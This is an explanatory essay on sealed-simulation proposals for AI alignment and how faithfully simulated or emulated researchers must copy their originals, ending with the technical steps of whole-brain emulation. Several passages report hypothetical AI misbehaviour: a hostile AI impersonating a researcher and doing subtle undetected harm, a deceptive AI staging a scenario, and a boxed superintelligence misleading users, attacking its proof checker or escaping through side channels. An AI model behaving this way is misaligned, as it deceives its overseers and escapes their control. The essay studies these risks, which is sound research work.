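# How faithful must simulated researchers be? Brain emulation and learned imitation in sealed alignment simulations

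## The sealed-simulation idea and the two kinds of mind proposed for it

In research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), a sealed simulation is a computation that takes no outside input once it starts and returns one answer at the end. Several proposals would put researchers inside one, as copies of living people with far more time to think than anyone outside has. The AI or the people outside would then act on the copies' conclusions. Nobody has built such a system. The proposals are mathematical definitions and thought experiments, and most began as blog and forum posts.

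The sealed-simulation idea is attractive because it offers more time to decide what goal to give a powerful AI. Moral philosophers have argued over that question for thousands of years without agreeing, and people who expect such an AI soon doubt that they can settle it first. They would therefore leave it to simulated researchers.

In a sealed simulation, the designers choose one or more researchers whose judgement and honesty they trust, and specify a copy of each precisely enough that a computer could in principle run it. The living person whom a simulated researcher copies is called the original. The designers place the copies in a closed environment with ample (in some versions, unlimited) computing power and set them a question, such as what goal a superintelligent AI should have. The copies work for years or centuries of subjective time, which is time as they experience it and can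 differ from the time that passes outside. When they finish, they write their answer in an agreed place. The outer system, meaning the AI or the people who run the simulation or only reason about what it would return, then acts on the answer.

The ban on input protects the copies from the outer system. If the outer system is an AI whose goal will be whatever the copies decide, an easy goal would suit it better than a hard one, and it might talk the copies into choosing an easy one if it could send them a message. Alignment researchers often discuss "boxing" an AI, which means cutting it off so that it cannot influence people. Here the simulated people are boxed instead, so that the AI cannot influence them. A deterministic program with no input also has only one possible output, so the AI cannot change the answer by sending signals.

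Sealing the simulation also keeps out help. If a copy starts to go wrong in its third year, nobody outside can correct it. A copy's horizon is the number of steps, or the subjective time, that it runs without outside correction. The scheme's appeal is its long horizon, which also makes the quality of the copies a difficult question.

### Emulation and imitation

Writers on the subject mostly have one of two kinds of copy in mind. A whole-brain emulation is a program that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. The economist Robin Hanson, interviewed in Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, described the idea as porting the software in a specific human brain to new hardware, and compared it to moving a program off an old computer. An ordinary emulator lets a laptop run a 1980s arcade game by reproducing the old machine's operations one by one.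 The original game runs on top with all its bugs, including undiscovered ones.

A learned imitation is a model trained to predict and reproduce what a person says or does. It doesn't have to work the way the brain does. An assistant who has handled someone's letters for ten years can often write the reply the employer would have written, while knowing nothing about the employer's neurons. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined such a program in *implementing our considered judgment*. It answers questions on his behalf. With probability 1% it asks him for help, and otherwise it gives the answer it predicts he would have given. His occasional real answers provide a check on the predictor, but a sealed simulation would remove them.

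Brain emulation is like a program that emulates an old game machine's circuits, while learned imitation is like an assistant who has learned to write letters as their employer would. If the emulator reproduces the circuits correctly, it will behave correctly even in parts of the game that no one has ever reached. The assistant may not know how to answer a letter on a subject the employer never wrote about. But a small mistake in the emulated circuits may make the game unplayable, whereas even a mediocre assistant can write plausible letters.

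### Christiano's mathematical person

The most discussed version of the scheme fits neither description. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out to make precise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano did not consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but offered it as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without restrictions.

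The definition has two main parts, H and T. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain. T is an idealized computer for that person to use, something like a Python terminal with unlimited memory. The person works at the terminal for as long as it takes, then outputs a single number, the utility U, which the outer AI tries to maximize.

The outer AI is told to raise a number that it cannot touch, but Christiano thought its behavior could still affect that number. The people inside, with unlimited computing power, could simulate the outer AI, watch how it reasons and behaves, and return a high number if it behaves well. They might, for example, reward it for replacing itself with a quite different and safer sort of agent. The seal is therefore weaker than it first appears, even though no message gets in. Christiano expected the people inside to simulate the AI only once they were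 capable enough to do it safely.

The person starts out alone. Christiano supposed that they would first make a pleasant place to live and then find company in further copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or simulations of whole worlds like Earth. Critics thought this far too much to ask of one individual, who would have to found a society of copies and keep everyone's values steady, including their own, before the real work could begin. The person could also hang the terminal forever by running a program that never stops. A rule that halts any program after, say, a million years of running time would protect a beginner from this, but it would also prevent the enormous calculations that the researchers might need later.

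This proposal differs from others in how it obtains H. The definition calls for a brute-force search through possible programs for one that explains recordings of a real person's brain. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the result as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real human. A later reply in the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, evidently by Christiano himself, describes it as the simplest model consistent with the person's observed inputs and outputs, and adds that newer approaches have mostly superseded this part of the idea. The two descriptions differ slightly, because brain recordings constrain at least somewhat how the model works, while inputs and outputs constrain only how it behaves, which brings the model closer to an imitation.

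In either case, H is a description that singles out one program among infinitely many, and nobody needs to have the program in hand. This distinguishes it from a scan, which a laboratory makes by measuring tissue, and a trained network, which engineers make by adjusting weights until its predictions improve. Both of those are objects that can be stored and run. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the utility function in Christiano's scheme to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define but is very hard to compute exactly. An early critic gave a more extreme example, in which the definition discards the brain recordings, keeps only their cryptographic hash, and adds a step that searches for the data behind it. The hash is a string computed from the data that is long enough to be unique to them and that nobody can feasibly reverse. The new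 definition singles out exactly the same person, but an AI that cannot break the hash learns nothing about that person from it.

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already raised doubts about whether the search would find the right program. Christiano considered definitions that rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If the universe follows short deterministic laws, the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour may consist of those laws plus directions for finding the person. Such a program predicts the person well, but it does not isolate a person who could be extracted and placed at a terminal. A worse possibility is that an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person and tampering with what the person sees. The search might then select a program whose outputs that agent controls.

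The reply in *What is paul-boxing?* is optimistic because minds are fragile. A slightly wrong simulation of a mind soon makes bad predictions, which help the search by exposing the wrong candidates. This seems right for behavior that the recordings cover. It is much less reassuring about year three hundred in a closed world with an unlimited computer, since two candidates could agree on everything in the recordings and still behave differently there.

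*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a different objection, that every decision about what to include in the model is implicitly an ethical one. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so a modeller might leave it out. But the capacity to go hungry may be part of what lets people feel for others, so perhaps it should stay. This is a strong objection to hand-built models, but a weaker one to Christiano's definition, in which the search determines whether hunger is included. The essay's other questions still apply to his definition: whose brain, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long.

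### Leake's replayed day

Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), uses no separate model of the person. A computer generates a large random file called "the question", a gigabyte in Leake's illustration, and shows it to a user who knows the plan. The user spends a day with it and then saves an answer. The AI begins to act only after this, and its goal depends on what the user would have saved if the file had held something else, such as a request for the right utility function.

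The random file works as an address and contains no information about the user. No other place in the world is likely to hold the same gigabyte, so an AI with a good enough model of the world can use the file to locate that desk on that day. Because that day came before the AI began to act, the AI has no ordinary way of manipulating the person it is asking about.

Leake and Persson turned the idea into mathematics at Orthogonal, an alignment research group. They begin with a weighted set of possible universes and look in each for a pair of programs, f and g. The program f splits a state of the world, ω, into the file b and everything else, τ. The program g assembles a world from a file and a τ:

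f(ω) = (b, τ)  g(b′, τ) = ω′

Here b′ is the substitute question and ω′ is the world that contains it. A pair of programs gets more weight if the programs are simple and fast, and if ω and ω′ share much of their past, so that the swap changes little besides the file. ω′ then evolves under the laws of physics, and a similar search finds the answer in its future. The answer must include a signature computed from its own text and the question, which ties it to that question.

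The user's brain is part of τ, along with the rest of the planet. In theory, the copy is therefore as accurate as the physics, and it is the same person on the same morning, reading a different file. QACI does not assume an emulation or an imitation, although an AI that had to guess the answer in practice might well use something like either.

One day is not long enough to solve moral philosophy, so in QACI the user's answer can be a formula that calls for another one-day interval instead of a finished goal. The user's notes become the question for the next interval, and the process can repeat for as many days as the work takes. Each new instance of the user starts on the same morning, with no memory of the earlier intervals and only the notes to go on. No single mind runs for more than a day, so none has time to grow bored or strange, even though the notes may pass through millions of instances.

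Over that many repetitions, unlikely things happen. Critics imagined the user going for a walk and being killed by a truck, or dropping a cup on the keyboard and typing nonsense into the answer. Leake would guard against this by asking a thousand slightly different versions of the question at each step and filtering the replies. Critics also worried that an appealing but bad idea might spread through the notes. Leake thought this unlikely but had no other answer.

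### A civilization on an empty Earth

A QACI interval takes place in the present-day world, where other people are also building AI and might finish that day. The counterfactual civilization simulation, an informal proposal written up as an exercise, moves the researchers away from this competition. It assumes perfect knowledge of physics and of the present state of the world, and a computer that completes any finite calculation instantly.

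The designers gather enough researchers to sustain a population in an area with offices, laboratories and farms, called the "vessel". Above it they put a flag of chromium and zirconium tiles whose pattern encodes a large body of data, perhaps the whole of Wikipedia, so that the computer can find the vessel in a model made only of particles. The computer copies the vessel, runs the simulated Earth backwards to the earliest time when people could have breathed the air, places the vessel there and runs everything forward again. The original guess of around two billion years ago is far too early, because the air then held only a small fraction of today's oxygen. The researchers would need a date within roughly the last several hundred million years. They know where they are and why. They repopulate the planet, take as many generations as they need, and deliver their answer by building a second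 vessel with an agreed flag.

This is the most extreme form of emulation. The simulation covers every particle in the solar system, so nobody has to decide which details of a brain matter. After the first century, the copies' descendants do the work. These descendants have no originals, so by then the simulation has to be faithful to how people grow up, learn and teach their children.

The author saw that the settlers might die out and that another intelligent species might evolve and answer in their place. The design therefore stops the run if a hundred years go by without enough radio-frequency light leaving the atmosphere, and returns an error message with a few snapshots. The simulation stays sealed because the signal only travels outward. The check is weak, though, because it shows that somebody still has transmitters but gives little evidence of whether they care about the original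 question.

### Asking a predictive model for the textbook

Only the remaining version starts from a familiar kind of machine, a language model. *Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post, supposes that the model predicts real-world text well whatever it is asked to assume. The simplest prompt introduces a speaker called Alice as the world's best alignment researcher and opens an interview with her. But several kinds of character could produce the same good answers. Alice might be who she says she is, an overconfident person who got lucky, or a hostile AI pretending to be her. To make the lucky person less likely, the post adds evidence of ability to the prompt, such as 132 theorems with Alice's proofs. To expose the hostile AI, it describes worlds in which such an AI would benefit from revealing itself, but it acknowledges that one patient enough to do only subtle harm would go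 undetected.

A more ambitious prompt is designed to elicit a textbook on how to align a superhuman AI. It describes a history in which humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, makes any chip with more than 10,000 transistors a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its income on alignment for two thousand years. Researchers produce the textbook in the year 4000, and others spend a century checking it. The prompt ends where the textbook begins. The user can sample several textbooks from slightly different histories and compare them.

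In Alice's case the model imitates one person, and in the other it imitates an entire research community. Unlike in the example of the assistant with the letters, no one can check the output against a real person, because neither Alice nor the researchers of the year 4000 have originals. One commenter worried about what the model would infer from the history. A world that gives up computing for two thousand years is so improbable that the likelier explanation might be a deceptive AI that is already in control and staging the whole story for whoever is reading. Another doubted that the model would simulate any researchers at all. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds, and a language model might likewise produce the text of the book without simulating the two thousand years of thinking behind it.

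## What the safety argument needs from the simulated researchers

The case for acting on a sealed simulation's answer rests on trust in the originals. People outside trust certain living researchers. If the computation really does what those researchers would do with far more time, its answer deserves at least as much trust as theirs would. None of the proposals sets the argument out formally, but most of them depend on something close to these premises:

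1. The simulated researchers start with the originals' values and competence.
2. As they work they keep both, or change only in ways that the originals would endorse.
3. Nothing else in the computation steers the result.
4. The answer means outside what it meant inside.

All four assume that the original researchers, given enough time, would get the answer right or nearly right. Copying them accurately does not show that they would. When Christiano published his formalization in April 2012, one reader remarked that a village fool would fail at the task, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would not.

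Only the premise about the starting point depends entirely on fidelity. Whether the researchers keep their values depends partly on fidelity, because a copy has to change the way a person does. But people sometimes change for the worse, and a faithful copy would too.

The premise that nothing else steers the result depends mostly on how the designers build the closed world. A commenter on *The insulated goal program idea*, a post about an AI whose goal is to run such a simulation, warned that the inhabitants might build an unaligned AI that takes over from them, but thought designers could prevent this. Better copying would not remove the danger, because even perfectly copied people could be careless. Fidelity matters when the copying method itself could introduce another agent, as in Christiano's worry that a search for the person might select a program whose outputs some other agent controls.

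On the meaning of the answer, another commenter on the same post pointed out that nobody knows what data format would carry a goal from the inner program to the outer AI. The reply was that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents, already lets one write down a goal of the form "these programs should run", at least to a very rough approximation. Christiano avoided part of the problem by asking the people inside for a single number. But perfect fidelity makes one version of the problem worse. A perfect copy is exactly as selfish as the original, but the self it cares about is the copy. If the researchers conclude that self-interest is the correct morality, the copies would have the AI look after them, and the living people outside would get nothing, as a critic noted in 2012.

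### Five respects in which a copy can be faithful

Fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original in a stated respect, over a stated length of time and range of situations. A copy can match well in one respect and badly in another, and the consequences differ a good deal depending on where it falls short.

The first way a copy can differ from the original is in moment-to-moment behaviour, such as how it finishes a sentence, reacts to a joke or reaches for a pencil. A copy that fails badly at this talks nonsense or cannot hold a thought, and anyone who ran it for an hour before sealing the simulation would notice. Small mismatches hardly matter, since a copy that says "okay" where the original would say "fine" can prove the same theorems. Differences of this kind are therefore both the easiest to observe and the ones the safety argument can best tolerate.

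A copy might also talk exactly like a certain mathematician but have lost the mathematics. If it still learns normally and knows that something is missing, it can spend a few years relearning the subject from a textbook, and the simulation gives it enough time to do so. Losing the ability to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one is much worse, because the researcher will keep producing results and nobody outside the simulation can review and reject the bad ones. Still, missing knowledge or skill usually leads to a poor answer or none, and is unlikely to produce an answer that competently serves the wrong goal.

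We should expect that if the copies' values and judgement fail in unfamiliar situations. Nobody has ever owned an infinitely fast computer, had the power to create and delete other people at will, or had to choose a goal for a machine that may run the world. A copy could therefore match the original in every situation the original ever faced and still behave differently in these. The copies would then use all the originals' skill and patience to pursue something the originals would have hated, and greater competence would only make them more effective at it.

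The way a copy learns and changes has little effect over an afternoon, but over a century it accounts for most of what the researchers do. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagined sealing a datacenter full of geniuses, with a virtual world to live in, for the equivalent of 100 years. When it was opened, it should contain entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doubted that language models could do this. He argued that no set of notes can replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert, because that growth consists of changes in the brain. He thought a model could imitate "Joe today", and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning process in between, or at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field. He allowed that a model might be able to imitate one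 minute of what happens in the datacenter. Some commenters disagreed even about the century, arguing that a model might learn a great deal by writing explanations for itself and rereading them.

Whoever is right about language models, a copy's learning can go wrong in two ways. The copy may fail to learn, as an emulation with frozen connections would, leaving the researchers stalled and unable to follow their own notes from ten years earlier. Or it may learn by a rule that isn't the human one and gradually reach conclusions that no person would have reached, while still writing fluently. The second failure may be harder to detect, because the group could return a long, confident and well-argued document, whereas a stalled group will probably return thin work that reveals the problem.

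Because groups do most research, the copies also have to argue, concede, hold grudges and forgive about as much as the originals would. If they agree slightly too readily, they may settle on whatever the first confident speaker proposed, and if they forgive too slowly, they may split into camps that never deliver an answer. Studying each copy alone would reveal little of this. For some of the proposals, it isn't clear what fidelity in a group would mean. The person in Christiano's proposal may have further copies of himself for company, but no one has ever lived among a thousand copies of himself, so there is no original behaviour to match.

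### Answers that outsiders can check

How much of this fidelity the argument needs depends on what the people outside ask for. Suppose they ask for a proof of a particular theorem. A proof checker, which is a fairly small program, can check each step whether or not the researchers are honest. The researchers then need enough competence to find the proof, and hardly anything else about them matters. They could have the wrong values or be copies of the wrong people. The people outside must check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they intend, but they can do that before the simulation starts.

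In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) considered nearly this arrangement, with a boxed superintelligence that receives theorems and sends back proofs. Wyeth warned that it might still withhold proofs in a pattern designed to mislead its users, perhaps about how intelligent it is, attack the checker, or escape through a side channel. A sealed simulation that returns one proof and then stops leaves much less room for misleading patterns, since the only choice is whether to answer. A malicious output could still exploit a bug in the checker. Wyeth also doubted that such a box could be used for "something softer than mathematics".

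Much of what people want from simulated alignment researchers is harder to check than mathematics, but can be partly checked. Given a design for a safe AI, engineers can verify any proofs in it, build small versions, and look for mistakes. But they can't safely test the case they care about most, in which the finished system is far more capable than they are. For that case they have to rely on the simulated researchers' honesty and judgement, and so on the fidelity of the copies. Readers of a textbook with two thousand years of work behind it would also have to rely on the researchers, because they could follow the arguments only up to a point. If their values have drifted, the researchers will sincerely believe their bad arguments and will have had centuries to make them persuasive.

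A definition of what to value is the hard case because readers have no experiment or checker to test it with. They could reject an obviously monstrous definition if it came in a form people can read, but if they knew how to recognise the right one, they would have had less need of the simulation. In Christiano's version, they don't see the definition at all, because the AI acts on its own reasoning about what number the simulation would output.

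Small errors also matter more in a definition of value than in most answers, because a powerful AI would push the world as far as it could toward whatever counts as valuable under the definition. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimizes hard for it. Two definitions could match in almost every situation that arises today and still lead to completely different futures. A definition of value therefore requires much more of the copies than a proof does. They need sound values in strange circumstances, and they need to change as humans do and, if there is more than one researcher, to disagree as humans do.

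One of the commenters on *The insulated goal program idea* doubted that the researchers would ever produce such a definition. Reflection has no natural end, so they might produce only a series of improving approximations, each safe to act on only in situations its makers can assess. In that case the outer AI should optimize gently and stay within those limits. This precaution seems sensible even if the commenter is wrong about reflection, because an answer that isn't pushed to extremes can tolerate somewhat less faithful copies of the researchers. But it would rule out the kind of outer AI that Christiano's definition is written for, which maximizes a number without restriction.

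### Upload sufficiency

Most of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* concerns emulations that live openly alongside their originals, but it contains the most explicit attempt to say what a good copy would guarantee. Wyeth began with an existence proof. Scanning a person's brain and running the emulation faster than the person thinks would produce a more capable mind that was, quite plausibly, on the person's side. He then defined two degrees of being on a person's side.

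Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. Wyeth imagined an emulation that becomes the only real power in the world. If it had a comfortable environment and secure hardware, it would protect the original from danger and try to improve her life, and would not take her apart for atoms. If it built a successor that took her apart, that would be a mistake on its part.

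Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of acting only to satisfy the desires the original had before the scan. Wyeth was confident of the weak claim and thought the strong one approximately true of some people but not all. He granted that a torturer could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and so could someone who ran it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. The second case resembles a sealed simulation, except that in the simulation the surroundings and colleagues run at the same speed as the emulation, so it need not spend subjective weeks waiting for each reply.

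The sealed-simulation argument requires something between these two claims. A researcher who cares a little about their original won't give an answer that kills the original, but might give almost any other answer, whatever it does to the rest of humanity. Strong sufficiency is more than the argument requires. The researchers are given more time so that they can grow wiser in ways their originals would welcome, and a researcher who has done so no longer serves exactly the original's old desires.

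Wyeth worried that over a long run, an emulation made from a single scan would tend to drift away from its original, and would have to keep studying her to go on understanding her goals. He suspected that under most conditions strong sufficiency eventually decays into weak sufficiency, or something worse. This counts heavily against a sealed run, because the seal prevents any such study. As a substitute, the researchers could save a snapshot of themselves on the first day, wake it every few decades and ask what it thinks of them. But the snapshot would not be able to follow fifty years of argument, and if it stayed awake long enough to learn the argument, it would be changing too.

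Value drift usually means change over time in what a mind cares about, whether or not the mind was copied correctly. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter said that their own values had been different ten years earlier, and that a much faster copy would diverge sooner. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, and that he felt protective of his younger self and could not imagine wanting him dead. The commenter called that feeling of endorsement 70% tautology (people value what they now value), 20% after-the-fact justification, and only 10% real consistency, and could easily imagine becoming, after hundreds of years, someone their present self would find horrifying. Wyeth answered that he wanted to play with swords at four or five and still does, and that minds settle down in adulthood. The commenter agreed, but said that minds keep changing over decades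 and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

For a sealed simulation, the commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Wyeth's affection for his younger self supports the claim that an emulation wouldn't harm its original. But the safety argument needs the original to approve of the later self, which means looking at the researcher of year three hundred and agreeing to be bound by that person's conclusions. The researcher's own approval shows very little, because a successfully brainwashed person would also be pleased with the result.

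Asking the original at the outset isn't a reliable test either, because people often reject a conclusion until they have heard the argument for it. A simulation that returned only conclusions the original already accepted would be pointless. So the condition that the copies "change only in ways that the originals would endorse" needs an account of which arguments improve a person and which corrupt them, and there is no agreed account. This is probably the weakest point in the argument, and it would remain even if the copies were perfect.

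A different commenter under Wyeth's essay asked about the people being copied. The commenter had met a chief executive who was charming, good with people and almost completely amoral, knew of an elected official known for manipulating people, and had distant ancestors who left a place where they had freedom of worship to build communities where nobody could disagree. The commenter thought an AI perfectly aligned with any of these people would be as dangerous as a rogue machine. Greater fidelity can therefore make matters worse, because a more accurate copy of a cruel person is more reliably cruel.

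Wyeth's answer was to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could band together and enforce norms as it does now. That would not help a design in which one person sits alone at an all-powerful terminal. Even for a group, it assumes that no member becomes far more powerful than the others. A third participant made a similar point about any world of emulations, arguing that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and that uploading would allow larger ones than ever. Wyeth also suggested choosing the first people to upload for their philosophical competence. Another participant objected that such a group would not represent humanity because, for example, it would contain far too many atheists.

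Careful selection looks more promising for a sealed simulation than for Wyeth's open society, because the designers need only a few people and can take their time. But it still depends on judging character from outside, which can be difficult, as with the executive who seemed merely charming until the commenter saw through the act.

### What could go wrong with a perfect copy

Even if the original researchers are good people and their copies are perfect, the simulation's answer could still be bad, and it helps to know how bad before worrying about copying errors. Two gaps separate that answer from the one the designers hoped for. The first is between what the simulated researchers do and what the originals would have done in the same closed world. Copying errors cause this gap, and higher fidelity closes it. The second, which higher fidelity can't close, is between what the originals would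 do after centuries in a closed world and what they would today want anyone to do.

In 2012, a critic of Christiano's proposal compared the simulated person to someone who is kidnapped, put in a box, and told to spend the rest of their life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. That person might well become resentful. After ten years they might be mentally ill, and they might give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulation made from a snapshot of their brain would feel exactly the same way, and a more accurate snapshot would make this more certain. The designers could not simply cut out the parts of the brain responsible for boredom and resentment. Entertainment might distract the person or change their values, and ending the run as soon as the answer arrives would leave them to think about their own approaching death.

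Christiano replied that the example was not quite right, because the person in his proposal would soon have a pleasant home and company. This is a fair answer to the picture of a prisoner in a bare cell, since the person could fix their isolation, provided they did it well and before it had done much harm. The same critic then replied that when someone builds a whole environment from nothing, the first decisions might shape all the later ones and make the outcome chaotic, and that the building itself could change the person's character about as much as an untested psychedelic would. The critic conceded that the final result might still be good enough.

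Giving the simulated researcher company also raises moral problems. Another critic objected that no moral person would look for colleagues by simulating a world like Earth, because it would contain all of Earth's suffering and the simulated researcher would have caused it. In this case, a faithful copy of a decent person would refuse to carry out a part of the plan that a slightly less compassionate copy would accept.

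The researchers could slide into self-gratification without any great crisis. A lonely researcher might create one attractive companion, and things could get worse from there. With complete control over their world and no deadline, the researchers could always find a reason to put off moral philosophy until next year. Those who intend never to give in would be relying on willpower that nobody has ever had to sustain for centuries.

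Self-modification is harder to assess, because Christiano's proposal allows it. A reader asked what would happen to a definition based on one present-day brain when future humans changed themselves a great deal. Christiano answered that the original brain only starts the process. The person can then run many simulations, some quite exotic, including simulations of the sorts of minds humans might become. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but it also lets the researcher change what they care about, deliberately or by mistake. After such a change, the simulation no longer contains a faithful copy of the original.

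Christiano raised the possibility that the person might discover that they were hypothetical. Someone who wakes up beside an infinitely powerful computer will soon work out that their situation is not ordinary. Christiano said that his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change in that position. He was half joking, but such a change could lead the copy to a different answer from the original's. The original gives little weight to people who exist only inside a definition, but the copy is one of them and has friends who are too. In Leake's scheme, which uses a random file, the user would discover this within minutes, because a user who knows the plan and finds a readable request in the file can tell that this is not the version of the day that really happened.

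Christiano later moved away from this feature of his proposal. One of his concerns was that the 2012 version relied on hypothetical humans "very unlike those existing in the real world", who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In a newer formulation, he wanted the judges to live in the real world, protected by their AI, and ideally to be unable to tell that their judgement played a special part. This gives up the sealed environment but keeps the extra time, since the judges could deliberate however they liked and would judge the AI's behaviour only after a very long time.

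Using many perfect copies of one researcher would help against accidental errors, since the group can outvote a copy that makes one, but it wouldn't help against a weakness they all share. If the original tends to fall for a certain wrong argument, every copy does too, and when one of them comes up with that argument and passes it on, the others are likely to find it convincing.

A more general defence of the perfect copy is that the simulated researchers can foresee any danger that people can foresee today. They could quarantine risky experiments and watch one another for signs of trouble. Sceptics replied that the researchers might think of a danger too late, after altering themselves, and that people now understand the pressures they face far better than the pressures their simulated selves would face. Both sides could agree to identify as many dangers as possible and make sure the original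 researchers know about them before anyone copies them.

### Exact identity as a standard

An exact copy of a good researcher can therefore return a bad answer, after thirty lonely years or one unlucky early decision, so exactness is not sufficient for safety. It isn't necessary either. The copy would also start to differ from the original within the first second, because the two have different experiences, and a copy that stayed exactly as the original was on the first day could learn nothing.

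The safety argument might tolerate some difference between a simulated researcher and the original. Wyeth discussed the case of a truly selfless altruist, who is roughly aligned with many other altruists though none of them is an emulation of any other. An emulation of his friends might therefore serve him as well as an emulation of himself. Wyeth doubted that such people share exactly the same values, and suspected that each would build a slightly different ideal world. But the designers of a sealed simulation have presumably chosen their researcher from several candidates, any of whom they would have accepted. A copying error should not trouble them much if it changes the researcher no more than choosing another candidate would have.

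It is hard to know that an error is harmless in this way. Two living candidates differ in ordinary ways and both have working minds, but a damaged copy may differ from its original in a way that no living person differs from another. Wyeth also thought that a person's values might be about as complex as their whole mind, so that finding out what the values are would more or less require running the mind. If that is right, the designers can't copy the values carefully and the rest carelessly. They would have to know which errors elsewhere in the mind leave its values and judgement intact.

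## Whole-brain emulation: which details of the brain must be right

To know which errors in an emulation would leave a person's values and judgement intact, we need to know which physical details of the brain matter. Copying all of them would take something like the particle-by-particle simulation of the empty Earth, so any practical emulation leaves most of them out. In their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom arranged the options by level of detail. The coarsest models contain only connected brain regions, finer ones contain networks of individual neurons that fire, and the finest track proteins and single molecules. Each finer level takes more measurement and computing, and neuroscientists still don't know how detailed a faithful copy has to be.

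*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes its definitions from the roadmap. It calls a model an emulation only if the model behaves as the brain does for the same internal reasons. A model that matches only the brain's outputs is a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

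A model can meet this definition and still be a poor copy, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity. According to the web edition, *Research Report*, a minimal emulation needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), a diversity of cell types, neurons that are at least simple firing units, and time steps short enough to follow the firing. The list omits the feature that matters most for a long run, plasticity, which is the brain's ability to change its connections with experience. A model whose connections never change can therefore qualify. However, the project's leader, Schons (2026), argued in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must include plasticity, and that no existing model has all the components it needs.

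### From tissue to a running program

Every current method of mapping a brain at the necessary resolution destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then slice it and photograph it under a microscope. The neurons' activity at that moment is lost, but this is probably harmless. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients can wake with their memories and character intact, so both must survive in the physical structure. The fixation has to preserve that structure, including the molecules at each synapse. If it washes out a molecule that later proves important, researchers cannot recover the lost information.

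The images then have to show both shape and chemistry. Electron microscopes resolve the finest branches of a neuron, but reveal little about which signalling chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors receive them. In expansion microscopy, a newer method, researchers swell the tissue in a water-absorbing gel until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also stain the swollen tissue for particular proteins, and one team has made more than 20 visible in a single mouse brain specimen. If a scan misses this chemistry, the emulation's builders know that two neurons connect but have to guess how one affects the other.

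Next, software traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a complete map of the wiring. It typically makes two kinds of error, which people have to find and correct. A split cuts a branch off its neuron, which silences all the synapses on that branch, and a merge joins two neurons into one, which lets signals leak between circuits. The largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. Its original release included only 104 corrected neurons out of some 16,000 cells, and experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. Schons credits PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, with reducing human proofreading about eightyfold, which would still leave nearly 4 billion hours.

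It isn't clear how many wiring errors a copy could tolerate. Zanichelli and colleagues note that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two healthy worms of the same age, which suggests that a brain can work with a lot of variation in its wiring. But that variation may be part of what makes a particular researcher who she is, so a copy with many small wiring errors might have a healthy mind without being a copy of her.

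The next step, inferring what each part does, is probably the hardest. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that it doesn't give the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Even a synapse's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, can be uncertain. When researchers altered the structure of a model of the fly's visual system, they found that the model depended strongly on having the correct signs.

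Researchers can fill some of these gaps in animals by recording neurons, or by activating chosen neurons with light and recording how others respond. They can't do this at scale in people. The best surgical probes have recorded about 100 human neurons at once, for ten to twenty minutes, and nobody can stimulate chosen neurons one by one in a living human brain. The builders would therefore have to estimate the missing properties from the dead tissue, using relationships learned from other brains. Where the tissue gives no clue, they would have to use averages, which could make the emulation more like a generic person in those respects.

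More recordings would help, but an emulation could match them well and still have the details wrong, because neurons and synapses with quite different properties can combine to produce almost the same activity. Christiano's search for a program that explains a person's brain recordings faces this difficulty, since two candidate programs could fit all the data and behave differently later.

Finally, a running brain model needs a body, because a brain normally receives input from breathing, hunger, hormones and movement. It also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread through a region and change how all its neurons respond. Most models leave these out. In one experiment on worms, researchers activated neurons one by one and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram because some travelled outside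 the synapses, so even a perfect wiring diagram would have led to wrong predictions.

### Forward dynamics and update rules

The brain's processes differ greatly in speed, and the slow ones are the least understood. Forward dynamics are how neurons respond to their inputs from moment to moment, with the connections held fixed. Update rules are how experience changes the connections and the cells themselves over minutes to years. A common simple model of a neuron makes the difference easy to see:

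τ dVᵢ/dt = V_rest − Vᵢ + R Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

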